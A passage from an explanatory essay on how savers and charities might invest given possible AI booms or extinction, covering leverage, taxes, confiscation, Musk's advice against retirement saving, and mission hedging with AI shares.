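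The example also takes the fund's price as given. If many people feared for their wages and bought the fund, its price would rise, as in Chen's model. A 10% higher price would lower the best share to put in the fund from 23% to 2% for an investor with safe wages, and from 53% to 37% for one whose wages were at risk. Investors cannot all hold more AI shares than average. At market prices, only those whose income is more exposed to AI than other investors', or who think a boom is more likely than others do, have a reason to hold more.

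### Borrowing, wrong winners and taxes

Someone who thinks a boom is more likely than not might want to borrow money to buy more of the AI fund. But the fund could fall before it rises. An investor with 100 who borrows another 100 owns 200 of the fund. If its price halves, their holding is worth no more than the debt, and the lender will sell it, so the investor would gain nothing from a boom the following year.

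Even without a forced sale, too much borrowing lowers the long-run growth of wealth. With a risk premium of five points and volatility of 20%, Merton's rule gives an investor with γ = 1 a risky share of 125%. At twice that share, their wealth would grow no faster in the long run than the safe asset, and at higher shares it would grow more slowly, because recovering from a loss takes a larger percentage gain.

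The AI fund might also own the wrong companies. Ordinary investors cannot buy most private companies, some of which could be among the biggest winners, and they may pick badly among the companies they can buy. Suppose the fund has a one-in-five chance of losing half its value in a boom instead of tripling. For the investor with risky wages, the best share to put in the fund then falls from 53% to 22%. If a broader fund were certain to return 2.5 times the investment in a boom, the same as the narrow fund's average, the best share would be 33%.

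Governments may also redistribute the gains. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, review proposals including taxes on capital, computing power and robots, a universal basic income, and "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in productive assets. They expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of the physical capital that AI needs, such as computers and robots. They therefore think universal basic capital and a basic income funded by taxes on capital are the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently.

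Taxes on profits and government payments would both make AI shares less useful as insurance. In the example, a 25% tax on the fund's profits in a boom would lower the best allocation to the fund from 53% to 33%. If the government also gave the investor 80 to replace their lost wages, the best allocation would be zero.

People in countries without large AI companies might not receive such payments. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, the profits of foreign-owned AI leave the country, and the local government may be unable to tax them. People living there have a stronger reason to own foreign AI shares, but a foreign government might not let them keep the profits.

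### Closed markets and confiscation

The long record of the US stock market can overstate how reliably shares store value. In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999), the economists Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann collected share prices from 39 markets. Between 1921 and 1996, US share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Leaving out dividends, $1 grew to about $23 at the US rate and to less than $2 at the median rate.

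In some countries, investors lost everything. The St Petersburg stock exchange closed when the First World War began in 1914 and reopened only briefly in early 1917. The Bolsheviks took power later that year, nationalised banks and then industry, and repudiated the state's debts in early 1918. Splitting savings between Russian shares and Russian government bonds would not have protected an investor, though holding assets abroad might have.

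A temporary closure can be nearly as harmful to someone who needs their savings immediately. The Tokyo exchange closed in August 1945 and did not reopen until May 1949. If a boom cut an investor's wages while markets were closed, they could not sell their fund holdings to pay the rent, even if the fund had tripled in value.

Governments may also be most likely to take an asset just when it becomes most valuable. In 1933 the US government ordered people to hand in most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce, and early the next year it raised the official price to $35. People who had bought gold to protect against a weaker dollar had to give it up before the dollar's official value fell. An AI company that suddenly became essential to the economy or to national security could be a similar target.

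Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the government takes over the AI fund in a boom and pays nothing for it. The best share to hold in the fund then falls from 53% to 15% for the investor with risky wages. Confiscation and extinction both make the fund worthless, but confiscation changes the portfolio much more because the investor is still alive, has lost most of their wages and badly needs the money.

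These cases are a reason to spread investments across countries and types of asset, but they don't show that AI makes confiscation likely. Most followed wars or revolutions, and a government with a booming economy could raise plenty of money through ordinary taxes.

### Should people stop saving for retirement?

In January 2026, Elon Musk advised people not to save for retirement and predicted abundance and perhaps a "universal high income." According to HousingWire, he said that saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true," a condition that some headlines left out. He also admitted to being more optimistic than most people (Fortune, 2026). In late October, he repeated on X that saving for the distant future was pointless, according to IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* (2026).

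Nate Soares stopped saving because of the risk of extinction, the opposite of Musk's reason, but most published replies addressed Musk's claim. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026), seven financial and technology experts urged workers to keep planning for retirement. In *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion, Says Saving for Retirement Is Pointless*, Terzo (2026) contrasted Musk's fortune with a Social Security cheque of $2,095.

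The most detailed reply was Varghese's (2026) column for readers in the United Arab Emirates, *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* AI might reduce a household's bills by 100 dirhams a month but its pay by 400, leaving it worse off despite lower prices. Robots might build apartments cheaply, but rents near a good school would still depend on how many people wanted to live there. A migrant worker who plans to retire abroad cannot budget for a universal high income without knowing which country would pay it, how much it would pay and when it would start.

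Varghese accepts that people could save less if housing or care became cheaper and stayed cheap, or if they gained a dependable new income. But they may not know whether they can save less until they have only a few working years left. In the earlier example of a 40-year-old facing a 50% risk of extinction, stopping contributions made sense partly because the danger would pass after exactly ten years, leaving fifteen years to catch up. Uncertainty about wages and prices may never end at such a definite time.

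A rough calculation shows how confident someone would have to be to save nothing. Suppose a worker spends their whole salary of $80,000 a year and would retire on Social Security payments of $2,095 a month, or about $25,000 a year. With γ = 1, an extra dollar in retirement would be worth 3.2 times as much to them as a dollar now. Saving nothing is therefore best only if the chance that extinction or abundance will make money useless by then is above 69%. With γ = 2, the extra dollar would be worth ten times as much, and the threshold is 90%. Interest and tax relief on pensions would raise these thresholds, while impatience would lower them. A smaller chance would still be a reason for the worker to save less than they otherwise would.

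Musk is right that savings would hardly matter in a world of real abundance that everyone shared. But the advice to stop saving requires near-certainty that such a world is coming, and being wrong would cost an ordinary worker far more than Musk. Some people who take AI seriously have drawn the opposite conclusion. One person who replied to Annapurna's question on LessWrong was trying to be more careful with money, to get through whatever upheaval AI might bring.

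### Investing for a cause

Charities and donors also invest money they will spend later. For them, the value of an extra dollar depends on how much good it would do in each scenario. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran showed that a foundation may do best by investing more in companies whose activities it opposes, a strategy known as mission hedging. A climate charity that owns oil shares, for example, would have more to spend if oil companies prospered and emissions rose.

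A charity that works on the dangers of AI might own AI shares for the same reason, a strategy called mission hedging. The case for it depends on whether the charity could still spend the money well when the shares paid off. Suppose the charity has 100 to invest in the same bond and AI fund, has no other income, and gets diminishing returns from its spending. If money is equally useful after ordinary progress and during a boom, the best allocation to the AI fund is 13%. If money is twice as useful in a boom, the best allocation is 52%. If it is only half as useful, perhaps because the important decisions have already been made, the best allocation is zero.

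Extinction also affects this charity differently from an ordinary saver, because the charity's money might be extremely useful shortly beforehand, when it could help prevent the disaster. If the AI fund triples in the 10% extinction scenario while there is still time to act, and money is then four times as useful as in the other scenarios, the best share to hold in the AI fund rises from 13% to 62%. If AI killed everyone without warning, the scenario would again have no effect on the portfolio.

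A charity's best portfolio also depends on its cause's other donors. If most of the cause's money comes from people who became rich through AI, its funding will rise in an AI boom whatever the charity owns. Like the engineer at an AI company, the charity may need assets that pay off if there is no boom. A small donor can take more risk than a large one, because their gifts barely change the cause's total budget and so run into diminishing returns more slowly.

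Owning shares in AI companies could also do harm. A charity that profits from these companies might become reluctant to criticise them, or lose its supporters' trust. Buying existing shares gives a company no money directly, and a small purchase would hardly change the share price, but investing in a start-up could help pay for the work the charity wants to prevent.
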